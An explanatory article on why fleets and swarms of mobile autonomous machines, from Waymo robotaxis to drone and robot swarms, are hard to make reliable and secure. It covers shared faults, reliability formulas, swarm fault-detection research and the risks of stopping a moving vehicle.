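# Why fleets and swarms of mobile autonomous machines are hard to make reliable and secure

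## What are distributed mobile autonomous systems, and how do their failures compound?

Distributed mobile autonomous systems are groups of machines that move about and carry out tasks with little human control, and whose sensors, computers and support staff are spread across many places. Examples include robotaxis, delivery robots, survey drones and teams of search-and-rescue robots. Any one of these machines can break down, but the dependability of a group is harder to judge. A group may be more dependable than its members because it can lose a few and carry on, or less dependable because one flaw or one attacker can reach all of them.

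### Fleets and swarms

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the leading robotaxi service in the United States. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company's November 2026 recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, its entire driverless fleet. Each car carries its own passengers along its own route, independently of the others. But all of them depend on the company's driving software, maps and remote assistance, which is provided by human staff who respond to a vehicle's requests for help without driving it continuously.

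In a drone swarm, by contrast, no drone holds the whole plan. Suppose fifty small drones search a burnt forest for hot spots. Each keeps its distance from its neighbours, uses short-range radio to pass on what it finds, and moves to ground that no neighbour has covered. The search pattern results from many small exchanges.

A dozen four-legged robots that inspect a chemical works, climbing stairs and reading gauges, could be organized as a fleet or more like a swarm. If each robot walks a fixed round and reports to the control room, they are a small fleet, meaning many machines of one operator or maker that work separately but share software, services or staff. If the robots divide the rounds among themselves by radio, and one takes over when another falls, they are something like a swarm, meaning many machines that coordinate with one another, mostly through local exchanges, to do one task.

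Roboticists often define a swarm more narrowly. *Security in Swarm Robotics* (Laing, Ng and colleagues, 2016) starts from Şahin's 2005 definition, which requires a large number of autonomous robots, in a few groups of identical machines, each rather limited on its own and able to sense and communicate only nearby. The definition allows one global channel for loading a common program onto all the robots, provided that nobody uses it to coordinate them. So even a swarm that meets this definition can resemble a fleet in having a channel that all its machines share. The distinction between fleets and swarms matters mainly because problems in a fleet usually spread through whatever the machines share, while in a swarm they can also spread from neighbour to neighbour.

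### Faults, failures and what lies between them

Computer engineers use the words "failure", "error" and "fault" more strictly than most people do. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, or what investigators judge the cause to be. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it.

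A Waymo recall in spring 2026 shows the sequence. The fault was that, on faster roads, the driving system could detect standing water and slow down without stopping. This fault had no effect in dry weather. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), the first failure came on 20 April, when an empty car failed to stop at an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit.

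A failure can be partial, as when a robot's motors fail but its radio still works.

Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as continuity of correct service. An inspection robot that completes 99 of 100 rounds without a visible fault is more reliable than one that completes 90. They distinguish reliability from safety, which is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. The two can conflict, since a robotaxi that stops whenever it is in doubt may hurt nobody but provide unreliable service.

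Three more terms concern groups. In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several machines at once, as when a corrupt map update stops every car that loads it. In a cascade, a failure in one machine or service causes others to fail. For example, a stalled delivery robot blocks a narrow pavement, and the robots behind it drain their batteries while they wait. An attack surface is the set of all points at which an outsider can affect a system. For a delivery robot, it includes the radio, the cameras, the charging port, the staff accounts that can redirect it and the street signs in front of it.

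A shared fault, which is easy to confuse with a common-cause failure, becomes one only when something activates it in many machines together, such as a storm over a whole city. In a recall report about flooded roads, published by the US road-safety regulator, Waymo listed 3,791 vehicles and estimated that 100% of them had the defect (NHTSA, 2026). A second filing lists 3,871 vehicles capable of driverless freeway travel, again with an estimate of 100% (NHTSA, 2026). A figure of 100% is close to automatic for software because every car runs a copy, whereas a bad batch of brake parts usually affects only some cars. Only cars that met floodwater could have driven into it, so the 3,791 figure doesn't show how many did.

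### Four factors that make failure likelier or wider

Mobility comes first because it keeps changing the conditions a machine operates in. Programmers have long known that new bugs appear when they install old software in a new setting. Kuhn (2019), in *Interaction Explosion*, points out that for an autonomous system the setting is in some sense always new. He adds that decades of industrial accident studies found several interacting factors behind nearly every accident. A factory robot bolted to the floor meets few such combinations, while a car can meet roadworks, floods, parades and police officers in many different combinations. One of the November 2026 recalls came from such a combination. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that a Waymo car was following an officer's directions at a junction when something briefly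 hid the officer, and a collision followed.

Larger fleets multiply the problems that mobility exposes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) listed 444 Waymo vehicles in February 2024. The November 2026 count was 4,488. Recall counts don't exactly match fleet size, but these grew roughly tenfold in under three years. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, relays a report by the news site Semafor that the company wants to multiply its fleet by five in about 14 months. More generally, Kuhn expected that autonomous systems would soon number in the millions, whereas industrial systems of similar complexity numbered in the thousands in the last century.

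Distributed machines operate far from the people who could help or guard them, so every correction has to be sent by radio or made by someone who travels to the machine. Laing and colleagues describe the security problems this creates in a swarm. An attacker can seize a robot, read its data, tamper with the robot and return it to the swarm. Small robots have little power and memory to spare for encryption, and if checking a message takes too long, the scene it describes may already have changed.

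Unlike most of the systems on which engineers learned reliability, these machines face people who deliberately probe them for weaknesses. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the think tank CNAS, Scharre (2016) observes that everybody who works at a nuclear power plant wants it to run safely, whereas a military system has an enemy who wants it to fail. A robotaxi falls somewhere between the two because it faces vandals, pranksters, thieves and possibly hostile states. Laing and colleagues complain that much swarm research assumes surroundings without malice. They cite a study by Berghmans and Deckers, who simulated six attacks on a group of exploring robots and slowed or froze the exploration. The study simulated only one algorithm, so its results show that the weakness can exist but provide little evidence of how common it is.

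The factors also interact. Mobility brings a machine within reach of strangers, and distribution means no guard is nearby. Since the machines are copies of one another, whatever a stranger learns from one may apply to the others.

### Four meanings of "compound"

People can use "failures compound" to mean quite different things, and a fix for one kind of compounding may not help with another.

Sometimes they mean only that failures add up with exposure. The American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That was two of its 11 engagements, a rate that army investigators called unacceptable. But 60 batteries were in the field while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and the Defense Science Board task force that Scharre cites reckoned the possible encounters between Patriots and friendly aircraft in the millions. A very small chance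 per encounter was enough. The arithmetic for robotaxis is similar. Waymo completes more than 500,000 paid rides a week by its own figures, as relayed in UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*. If one ride in a million met some particular rare fault, that fault would show itself about every two weeks, and in a fleet five times as large, equally busy, about every three days. No car would have become any worse. (Whether a group survives such losses depends on how many members it can spare, which the standard reliability formulas express.)

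Several parts of a system can also fail at once from a single cause. At the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power, the reactors shut down as planned, and backup diesel generators started. Then a tsunami more than 40 feet high came over the plant's 30-foot walls and disabled 12 of the 13 generators. Having 13 generators protected the plant very well against one breaking, but hardly at all against a flood, because nearly all of them stood on low ground. Scharre calls this a common-mode failure, a term that means nearly the same as common-cause failure.

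Failures can also spread. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, an automated sell order completed in 20 minutes a sale that would normally have taken hours, high-frequency trading programs reacted to it, and the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% within minutes. Scharre notes that analysts still dispute how much each cause contributed, and that prosecutors later accused a trader of manipulation. Analysts broadly agree that the automated programs at least made the fall worse. Among robots, failures can spread physically, as in the San Francisco blackout, when stopped robotaxis queued for the same remote staff, or digitally, as when a worm passes from robot to robot without human help.

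The last meaning is that an opponent seeks failures out. Even if ordinary driving would trigger a fault only once in ten million miles, someone who knows about it can arrange the conditions on purpose. Scharre uses the term "behavioral hacking" for attacks that exploit a system's predictable behavior without breaking into it. The average failure rate from past operation is a weak guide against such an opponent, because the opponent chooses the inputs.

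Better components reduce the failures that accumulate across many machines and hours of operation, but they do much less against a flaw that all the machines share. Even if each car in a fleet fails only once a decade, a shared flaw could still make them all fail on the same afternoon.

### From Perrow's accidents to Scharre's copies

Before robotaxis existed, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that some accidents result more from a system's structure than from anyone's carelessness. These accidents happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, a disturbance spreads from part to part with no slack to contain it. When a system has both properties, serious accidents are rare but, over a long enough time, inevitable,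 which is why Perrow called them normal.

Perrow's textbook case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which Scharre retells. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve in their line closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened, then stuck open, and its indicator failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators, with some 2,000 alarms in the control room, found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and 20 minutes. Each fault was ordinary, and Perrow saw the essence of the accident in "the interaction of multiple failures that are not in a direct operational sequence".

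Perrow's account applies only partly to a group of moving machines. The parts of a single robotaxi are tightly coupled, since its sensors, software and brakes affect each other within fractions of a second. Two robotaxis in different districts are loosely coupled, so a breakdown in one doesn't affect the other. The coupling tightens when cars share a software release, a data network, a team of remote staff or a junction. Perrow's account also doesn't specify how often accidents will happen, which an operator needs to know. An accident that is "inevitable over a long enough time" could happen once a century or once a week. Scharre accepts that nobody can predict the rate accurately in advance, and that nuclear power and space travel have become safer since the 1970s.

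Scharre's contribution was to ask what happens when the complex system is an autonomous weapon that exists in many copies. He measures a machine's danger by its damage potential, which is the harm it could do after it starts to fail and before a human can correct it. That depends on how hazardous the task is and how long the correction takes. He compares two weapons that home in on radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes toward a target that a person has chosen, while the Harpy, a loitering munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same faulty target recognition, the Harpy would have far more chances to find and hit the wrong target.

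Thousands of identical machines may make the same mistake in the same way at the same time, which is very unlikely among thousands of soldiers because people differ. Scharre sees this as a danger even if an autonomous weapon might fail less often than a human-controlled one. In 2003, the Patriot missile system's human operators could halt it after each mistaken shooting. He argues that without them, it might have kept firing at friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles.

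This scenario rests on reasoning, and Scharre said that such weapons generally did not exist when he wrote. Civilian fleets now supply some evidence. Their recall filings routinely confirm his premise that every copy shares the same flaw. They do not show the mass failure he feared, but they do show that a repair can also reach every copy, a point he gave less weight. Fox Business reported that Waymo had sent an interim update to every affected car by 20 April, the day of the flood incident. However, an ineffective update also reaches every car. According to The Straits Times, federal investigators want to know whether an update from late 2025 failed to keep Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses, since most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed the remedy.

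One flaw can halt a service across a whole fleet even if most of the cars never misbehave. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 after several robotaxis entered active construction zones, and the company then stopped freeway driving throughout the United States. Avižienis and colleagues would class this as a shutdown, an intentional halt by somebody with authority, rather than a failure, though passengers lose freeway service either way.

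### The case for distribution

Many roboticists would argue the opposite, that distribution makes a system more resilient. Three Mile Island had one damaged reactor and one control room, and distribution removes the reliance on single, central components like these. Laing and colleagues name resilience as one of the main attractions of a swarm. Many robots collect the same data, so losing a few hardly matters, and control is decentralised, so there is no single point of failure. If ten of the fifty drones over the burnt forest crash, the other forty can close the gaps, whereas a search that relies on one large drone ends if that drone crashes.

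This argument is strong when robots are lost one at a time and for unrelated reasons, but weaker when the losses share a cause. Robots that are interchangeable by definition are also alike, down to their bugs, and the channel that loads a common program onto all of them is a central point of failure. The argument also assumes that a failed robot stops participating. Spare robots may not help if it stays in the group and sends false reports.

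So both sides can be right about some groups of machines and wrong about others. Which side is right depends on how often failures happen separately or together in practice, and on how far a group can contain a failure once it has begun. Answering these questions requires evidence from incidents, experiments and operating records.

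## Does adding more machines make the group more reliable?

The answer depends first on how many members the job needs. Suppose a group has n machines, each machine works with probability r, and each fails for reasons of its own. If the job needs every machine, the group works with probability rⁿ, which shrinks as the group grows. If any one machine can do the job, the group fails only when all of them fail, so it works with probability 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, which climbs towards certainty. Most real groups fall somewhere between and need at least k of their n machines. Their reliability R is the chance that exactly k machines work, plus the chance that exactly k + 1 work, and so on up to n:

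R = Σ C(n, i) · rⁱ · (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n machines work. Setting k to n or 1 gives the two simpler formulas.

If each of 100 machines works with probability 0.99, the chance that all of them work is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so a job that needs the whole group will fail more often than it succeeds. If the job needs only 90 machines, the group fails only when 11 or more break down, and the chance of that is about six in a billion.

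Spare capacity helps small groups too. *Formalization and quantitative metrics for functional stability of edge computing systems* (2026) describes four drones carrying one load together. If each can lift only a quarter of the load, losing one leaves 75% of the lift needed, and the other three have to land. If each can lift 35%, any three can lift 105% of the load and fly on. If each drone has a 99% chance of completing the flight, this spare lift reduces the chance of a failed delivery from about 4% to 0.06%, but every drone needs 40% more lift than its share of the load requires. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) gives a similar calculation for five underwater vehicles, each with a 5% chance of failing during a 72-hour mission. The probability that at least four survive is 0.977, compared with 0.77 for all five.

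### A shared fault sets a floor

All these figures assume that the machines fail independently. Suppose the 100 machines also share a fault, perhaps in a software update, that disables all of them with probability 0.001. If c is the probability of the shared fault and F is the group's probability of failure from separate breakdowns, the total probability of failure is c + (1 − c) · F. For the group that needs 90 of its 100 machines, F was six in a billion, so the total is about 0.001, roughly 160,000 times as high as before. A group of 1,000 machines that needs 900 would have a far smaller F but almost the same total, because adding machines can't bring the total below c.

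A few machines are enough to bring a group close to the limit that shared faults set on its reliability. Suppose any single machine can do a job, each fails independently in 1 of 100 attempts, and a shared fault disables all of them in 1 of 1,000. One machine working alone fails about 11 times in 1,000 attempts. Adding a second reduces that to about 1.1, and a third to about 1.001. In a group of 100, the other 97 machines prevent almost no more failures. To improve reliability further, the operator has to make the shared fault rarer or keep it from reaching every machine, for instance by running different software on some of them.

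Parts inside a single machine can also fail together. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) proposes drones in which a separate safety monitor watches the main computer. The paper calculates reliability by assuming that the monitor and the computer fail independently, but it acknowledges that a shared power or clock line could bring down both.

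### Larger fleets meet rare events more often

Spare machines also don't help when a single event is enough to cause harm, as in a collision. If one robotaxi in a fleet of 100 hits a cyclist, the cyclist is hurt no matter how well the other 99 drove.

Suppose a dangerous event occurs on average once per million miles. A fleet that drives 100,000 miles a day will encounter one about every ten days on average, and a fleet ten times larger will encounter one about once a day. If the events are independent, the larger fleet will have none on about 37% of days and two or more on about 26%. To keep the events an average of ten days apart while growing tenfold, the operator has to make them ten times rarer per mile.

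The advantage of a large fleet here is that it discovers rare faults quickly. A single test car driving 100 miles a day would take about 27 years to encounter this event once. The operator gains more from the discovery if it can respond quickly. If a repair takes 30 days, the smaller fleet will have three more events in that time, on average, and the larger one will have 30.

### A half-broken robot can do more harm than a dead one

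The formulas above also assume that a machine either works or doesn't, and that a broken one merely stops contributing. Winfield and Nembrini (2006) complained in *Safety in numbers* that researchers often called swarms robust but less often supported the claim with analysis. They analysed a swarm whose robots use radio to stay together. Each robot regularly announces its presence and lists the neighbours it can hear, and a robot that is losing touch with the others turns round. The robots travel to a beacon and surround it, as marine robots might surround an oil spill.

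Winfield and Nembrini listed six faults that a single robot could have and worked out how each would affect five swarm behaviours, such as staying together or moving to a beacon. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, nine had minor effects and six had serious effects. All six serious cases involved a robot that could no longer travel but could still communicate, usually because its motors had failed. Its neighbours still receive its messages and try to stay near it, which holds the swarm back. Total failure was the least harmful fault, because a robot with no power sends no messages and the others drive round it as they would any other obstacle.

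This analysis was mostly qualitative, and it assumed that less than about 5% of the swarm had failed. It covered random faults but not design errors. Winfield and Nembrini argued that a swarm has no common-mode failure point because it has no chain of command, but identical robots can still share a design error.

Winfield and Nembrini also tried a formula that separates the two kinds of failure. If p₁ is the chance that a robot loses only its motors and p₆ the chance that it fails completely, a swarm of N robots works with probability (1 − p₁)ᴺ − p₆ᴺ. With p₁ at 0.001 and p₆ at 0.1, the best size is three or four robots. Reliability is 0.996 with three robots but only about 0.90 with 100, because each extra robot is one more that could lose its motors and anchor the swarm in place. They attached a "health warning" to this result, which is justified because the formula assumes that one anchored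 robot is enough to stop the swarm and that one surviving robot is enough to do the work. Neither is true of the swarm they studied.

### How strong is the anchor?

In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield (2013) used real robots to measure the anchoring effect. Ten e-pucks, which are small wheeled laboratory robots, had to move as a group to an infrared beacon.

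Each robot could sense only whether the beacon's light reached it, not where the beacon was. A robot steered away from any neighbour that came too close. After 2.5 seconds without having to do so, it turned towards its estimate of the group's centre. Robots that could see the beacon kept slightly more distance from their neighbours than robots shaded by others did. This difference moved the whole group towards the beacon at about 12 centimetres a minute, but only when there were at least five robots.

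Bjerknes and Winfield then made one or two robots fail during a run and measured what they called the self-repair time, which runs from the failure until the last of the escaping robots gets clear of the failed one's influence. The swarm "repairs" itself by leaving the broken robot behind. They did ten runs for each kind of failure.

| Failure | Mean self-repair time |
|---|---|
| Baseline (a failed robot that does not slow the swarm) | 328 seconds |
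| One robot completely dead | 387 seconds |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 seconds |
| One robot with dead motors only | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with dead motors only | 1,279 seconds, but the swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

A dead robot therefore delayed the swarm by about a minute, and a robot with dead motors and working sensors by about nine. The times for a single anchor had a standard deviation of 417 seconds, so ten runs give only a rough average, but the difference between the two kinds of failure is still large. In the runs with two anchors where the swarm did reach the beacon, as many as three healthy robots stayed behind with the failed ones.

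Bjerknes and Winfield began with the k-of-n formula, setting k, the smallest number of robots that can do the task, at five. They assumed a mean time before failure of eight hours for each robot, based on a study that tracked 13 robots over two years. Under these assumptions, a swarm of ten has a reliability of about 0.995 after 100 minutes and about 0.71 after five hours. If this model were complete, adding robots would keep the swarm working for longer.

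But a larger swarm takes longer to get away from an anchor. Its diameter grows with the square root of N, so it has further to go, and its speed falls by the same factor, so the self-repair time is proportional to N. From the 879 seconds measured with ten robots, Bjerknes and Winfield estimated about 88 seconds per robot. They also raised k to 90% of the swarm, because ten robots had always escaped one anchor but not always two.

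The resulting model gives a reliability of about 0.9 for 20 robots but only 0.5 for 40, because a larger swarm has more frequent failures and takes longer to escape each one. The same figures imply that a swarm of ten has a failure about every 48 minutes and needs about 15 minutes to get free, while a swarm of 40 has one about every 12 minutes and needs nearly an hour. The time between failures equals the escape time at about 18 robots, so in a larger swarm the next failure comes, on average, before the robots have escaped the last one.

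More dependable robots improved matters considerably. When Bjerknes and Winfield raised the mean time before failure from eight hours to 24, the swarm size with a reliability of 0.9 rose from 20 to 70. (They call this a fourfold increase in the robots' durability, but it is threefold.)

The figure of 40 robots is less certain than the general shape of the curve. Bjerknes and Winfield tested no swarm larger than ten, and they concede that the 90% rule may not hold in larger ones. Their model also treats every failure as an anchoring motor failure, while the eight-hour figure covers robot failures in general. In a real swarm, many failures would be harmless. Still, one counterexample is enough to show that swarms aren't automatically robust at every size.

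The argument covers only "team work", in which robots produce the result by interacting with each other. In parallel work, each robot could do the job alone and the others only speed it up. A robotaxi fleet does mostly parallel work, so a stuck car doesn't hold back cars in other districts, though it can still block a street.

Anchoring is only one way a partial failure can spread. In *Swarm Performance Indicators*, Milner, Sooriyabandara and Hauert (2023) simulated a warehouse where robots fetch requested items in a fixed order. With 25 healthy robots, the swarm delivered 39 items in 500 seconds. It delivered 35 when two robots were removed and 41 when two couldn't communicate. But when two robots could no longer deliver items, the total fell to 15, because every later order had to wait for the one that was stuck. Milner and colleagues therefore argue that nobody should call a swarm robust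 without saying which failures it tolerates, and how many.

The simulation also shows a limit on useful group size that is unrelated to faults. Output rose from 9 items with 5 robots to 74 with 100, then fell to 69 with 150.

### Few capable machines or many simple ones?

An operator with a fixed budget can't add machines without making each one cheaper. *Split over n resource sharing problem* (Soma, Talamali and colleagues, 2026) models this trade-off with disc-shaped agents that wander over a square until they have covered all of it. The total area of the discs is fixed, so in a group of n agents each disc has 1/n of that area.

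A moving disc-shaped agent sweeps a strip as wide as its diameter. Splitting it into n equal discs with the same total area makes each strip narrower by a factor of √n, so the combined width grows with √n. Whether the split is worthwhile depends on how much speed the smaller agents lose. If they lose none, more agents are always better, and 1,000 did best of the group sizes that Soma and colleagues tried. If speed shrinks in proportion to the radius, the two effects cancel and every group size does equally well. If it shrinks in proportion to the area, one large agent does best. When speed fell by a fixed amount for each extra agent, a group of about 417 did best.

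Soma and colleagues then assumed that smaller agents also break down more often, while all agents keep the same speed. In the milder version, each agent in the group of 1,000 had about a 0.7% chance of failing at each simulation step. That group still beat the single agent throughout, but small groups eventually fell behind it. In the harsher version, the chance was about 5%, and the single agent overtook groups of every size.

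The model favours the single agent by assuming that it never fails, which is true of no real robot. It favours the small agents by assuming that their size does not slow them down and that a failed agent stops without obstructing the others. The model therefore describes parallel work, where the simple formulas apply best, and even there the advantage of having more machines can disappear if the machines become fragile enough.

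### How robots notice a failing neighbour

Spare robots help only if the group can detect when they are needed. In *Reliability- and Connectivity-Constrained Age-of-Information Optimization for UAV Swarm IoT Data Collection* (2026), four simulated drones collect readings from ground sensors, and one drone disappears halfway through. The other three take over its sensors, and the average age of the readings rises by about 30%, roughly what one would expect after losing a quarter of the drones. Redundancy worked well in this simulation, but the planning software excluded the lost drone from the moment it failed, whereas real robots first have to detect the failure.

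Robots can detect a failed neighbour by watching for a regular signal. Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo (2009), in *From Fireflies to Fault-Tolerant Swarms of Robots*, point out that when one robot breaks down, another can repair it or take over its task. Their robots flash in step, as some fireflies do, and treat a neighbour that stops flashing as failed. This works when a robot shuts down completely, but a robot whose motors have failed keeps flashing if its light still works, and a robot programmed to deceive the others could do the same.

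A robot can also check its neighbours for faults by watching their behaviour. Millard (2016), in *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems*, calls for such active detection because adding robots doesn't fix the harm that partly failed ones cause. In his approach, each robot simulates its neighbours' control programs and compares the predicted movements with the real ones. Small prediction errors build up even when nothing is wrong, so the robot has to restart the simulation periodically from fresh observations.

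A moving robot has trouble telling which of its neighbours are stuck. If it has only a camera and can't measure its own motion exactly, a stuck neighbour seems to drift past, and a healthy one driving alongside seems to stand still. Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka (2025), in *Bugs with Features*, based their solution on young locusts, which march in short bursts. Each robot stops now and then to watch its neighbours and marks any that don't move as faulty. It avoids those robots when it sets off again.

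Stopping creates a new problem, because two healthy robots that pause at the same moment may each mistake the other for a broken one. When robots always avoided those they suspected of being broken, these mistakes split the swarm into groups that moved in different directions. Shefi and colleagues got better results when each robot chose at random, at every step, whether to treat a suspect as broken or healthy. They simulated swarms of 25, 40 and 60 robots in which none, 10% or 20% were stuck. Swarms that paused kept their common direction as well as or better than swarms that never paused, and the advantage grew with the number of stuck robots. When few or no robots were stuck, the pausing swarms were slower because some of their robots were standing still at any given moment.

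Faults that come and go are harder still, because the evidence may be gone by the time anybody checks. For example, a GPS receiver among tall buildings can give a wrong position for a few seconds and then recover. In *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms*, Oğuz, Garone and colleagues (2025) had each robot set up a backup route for messages in advance. The robot compares the information it receives over the two routes. If a statistical test shows that they differ too much, it switches to the backup until the fault passes. This kept formations of 20 robots in shape, with few false alarms. However, the method assumes a fault-free leader, and the backup would help little if both routes carried the same wrong information.

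### Servicing robots before they break

Most of this research tests sudden failures. In practice, many robots wear out gradually as dirt collects on their motors and sensors, which leaves time to act. *Predictive Fault Tolerance for Autonomous Robot Swarms* (O'Keeffe and Millard, 2023) simulated five robots digging a tunnel. A robot returned for maintenance when its motors or digging tool drew unusually high power, or when nearby robots stopped confirming that they had received its signal. In ten runs without maintenance, a total of nine robots ran out of battery power. With maintenance, none did, but the swarm used almost twice as much power as one without faults. The method was slow to detect wear in the digging tools because the robots spent little time digging and so gathered little evidence about them.

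A later, larger study, O'Keeffe's *Anticipating Degradation* (2025), simulated swarms of 5, 10 and 20 wheeled robots that collected items in an arena ten metres square and brought them back to a base. O'Keeffe first let motors or sensors wear out in 20, 40 or 60% of the robots without repair, and ran each combination ten times for 15 simulated minutes.

Redundancy worked in an open arena where every robot knew its own position. When 60% of a ten-robot swarm had failing motors, the faulty robots contributed almost nothing but did not hinder the rest. The healthy robots each collected a median of 11 items, compared with 10 in a swarm with no faults.

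The results were different when the robots had to pass through narrow corridors and could find their position only through a chain of neighbours leading back to base. In a swarm of ten, healthy robots collected a median of four items each when nothing failed, and none when a fifth of the swarm had motor faults. With 20 robots, the median stayed at five when the same share had motor faults. The extra robots protected the swarm here, apparently because enough of them remained to keep the chain intact. They protected it less against worn sensors, and the median fell from five to two when 60% of the 20 robots had them.

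O'Keeffe compared two ways of dealing with worn robots. In the reactive approach, the swarm shuts down a faulty robot where it stands, and a replacement starts from the base. In the predictive approach, the robot drives back to the base for maintenance while it still can. A robot that has been shut down no longer anchors the swarm, but it becomes an obstacle. Other robots spend longer near it as they find a way around, so they are more likely to fail there too and enlarge the obstacle. In the corridors, a few abandoned robots could stop all collection, even though replacements kept arriving.

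O'Keeffe used a method modelled on the immune system to find worn robots. Each robot stores five-second samples of its speed, turning and power use. A sample gains weight if it matches the robot's recent behaviour, and more if it also resembles a known fault. It loses weight if other robots behave the same way. When the weight passes a threshold, the swarm treats the robot as faulty. The method needs at least five robots for comparison, and it works less well if all the robots wear out in the same way at the same time, because each of them then looks more normal.

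With this detector, the predictive version collected 64 to 209% more than the reactive one in most settings, and 950% more in one where the reactive swarm had nearly come to a halt. These figures somewhat overstate its advantage, because the detector tended to flag robots while they could still do useful work, which favours a method that repairs them over one that abandons them. In a fairer comparison, with a reactive version that shuts robots down at the best possible moment, the predictive version usually came within a few per cent, and its results ranged from 16% worse to 50% better. The one clear exception was a swarm of five in the open arena that relied on a chain of neighbours for its position, which did 78% worse because five robots were too few to keep the chain together.

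All of these results come from simulations that assume a base where somebody can service the robots. The best time for a robot to turn back was when a part had lost 20 to 40% of its condition on O'Keeffe's scale. He expects that robots in real use will need to turn back earlier if the nearest safe place is further away.

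## Why is stopping or losing contact dangerous for a moving machine?

Any moving machine that can't continue its task, such as a worn robot turning back for maintenance, needs a safe place within reach. Computers in a data centre are easier to shut down. If an engineer switches off a faulty web server, its users see an error message and another server may take over. The faulty server can stay in its rack until somebody repairs it. When a moving machine shuts down, the consequences depend on where it is. A delivery robot that stops on a wide pavement is a nuisance, but on a railway crossing it could cause a crash. A quadcopter that cuts its motors in flight falls, and a legged robot that shuts down halfway up a staircase may topple onto whoever is behind it.

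Stopping also takes time. A car at 40 mph covers about 18 metres every second and needs more than 20 metres to stop under hard braking, so something has to keep steering it for the first few seconds of a shutdown. A drone can stop in mid-air, but hovering drains its battery, and within minutes it has to land on whatever is below. Switching off a server is also unsafe if moving machines depend on it.

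### The minimal risk condition

Engineers design automated vehicles to make a minimal risk manoeuvre when they can't continue a trip. The manoeuvre brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which is often a stop. In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) list nearly 30 reasons why a car might have to make one. Some are faults in the car, such as a failed sensor or power supply. Others come from outside, such as ice, fog or an interrupted radio link. The car may also reach the edge of its operational design domain, the set of roads, weather and times of day that its makers designed it for. The list also includes a group for situations that the designers never considered.

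Kröger and Brettin point out that a minimal risk condition is the least risky state available at that moment, which is not necessarily a safe one.

A car in trouble can stop in its lane, pull over to the roadside or continue to a safer place, such as a car park beyond the next exit. Stopping in the lane is easiest for a damaged car because it only has to brake. Pulling over also requires working steering, a view of the lanes beside the car and a free shoulder. Continuing exposes other road users to a faulty car for longer, but the car ends up in the best place to wait.

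The best choice depends heavily on how long help will take. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a car stopped in a fast lane has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision each minute, and a car stopped on the shoulder has a 1 in 200,000 chance each minute. Suppose also that pulling over with a faulty sensor carries a one-time 1 in 5,000 chance of a collision, and driving on to the car park carries a one-time 1 in 1,000 chance.

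| Choice | Collision risk if help takes 1 minute | Collision risk if help takes 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | 0.01% | 1.2% |
| Pull over | 0.02% | 0.08% |
| Continue to the car park | 0.1% | 0.1% |

With these numbers, stopping in the lane is the best choice if the car can move again within about two minutes and by far the worst if it has to wait two hours. The software has to choose before anybody knows how long the wait will be. Waits also tend to be longest when many cars stop together, as in the San Francisco blackout.

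The table leaves out harm to people who never touch the car. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) argues that using a stop as the fallback assumes everybody else can adapt to a stationary vehicle. It describes a robotaxi that stopped in the road near a fatal shooting in Austin, Texas, and blocked an ambulance until emergency workers steered the car out of the way. During severe weather in the same city, several robotaxis pulled over, but some stopped in places, including a ramp, where they still partly blocked traffic. The cases come from news reports and public records, so they illustrate the kinds of harm that stopping can cause but not how often it happens.

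Legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants the definition of the minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard. In the usual classification, a level 3 vehicle may rely on a human to take over when it reaches its limits, while a level 4 vehicle has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith writes that a car that pauses in an active lane to wait for remote assistance, where a human driver would not pause, arguably belongs in level 3.

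### When pulling over is the wrong choice

A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 shows that pulling over can do more harm than staying put. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her too, and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her 20 feet, according to Gioino (2026) in *“萝卜快跑”大规模故障后,自动驾驶牌照被曝暂停发放*, an article for Fortune China.

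Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent, which found that the car's software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. The software was programmed to pull out of traffic after a side collision, but in this case the car should have stayed still. Exponent also found that one of the car's cameras had the woman's feet and lower legs in view, but the software did not identify or track them as a person. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a collision.

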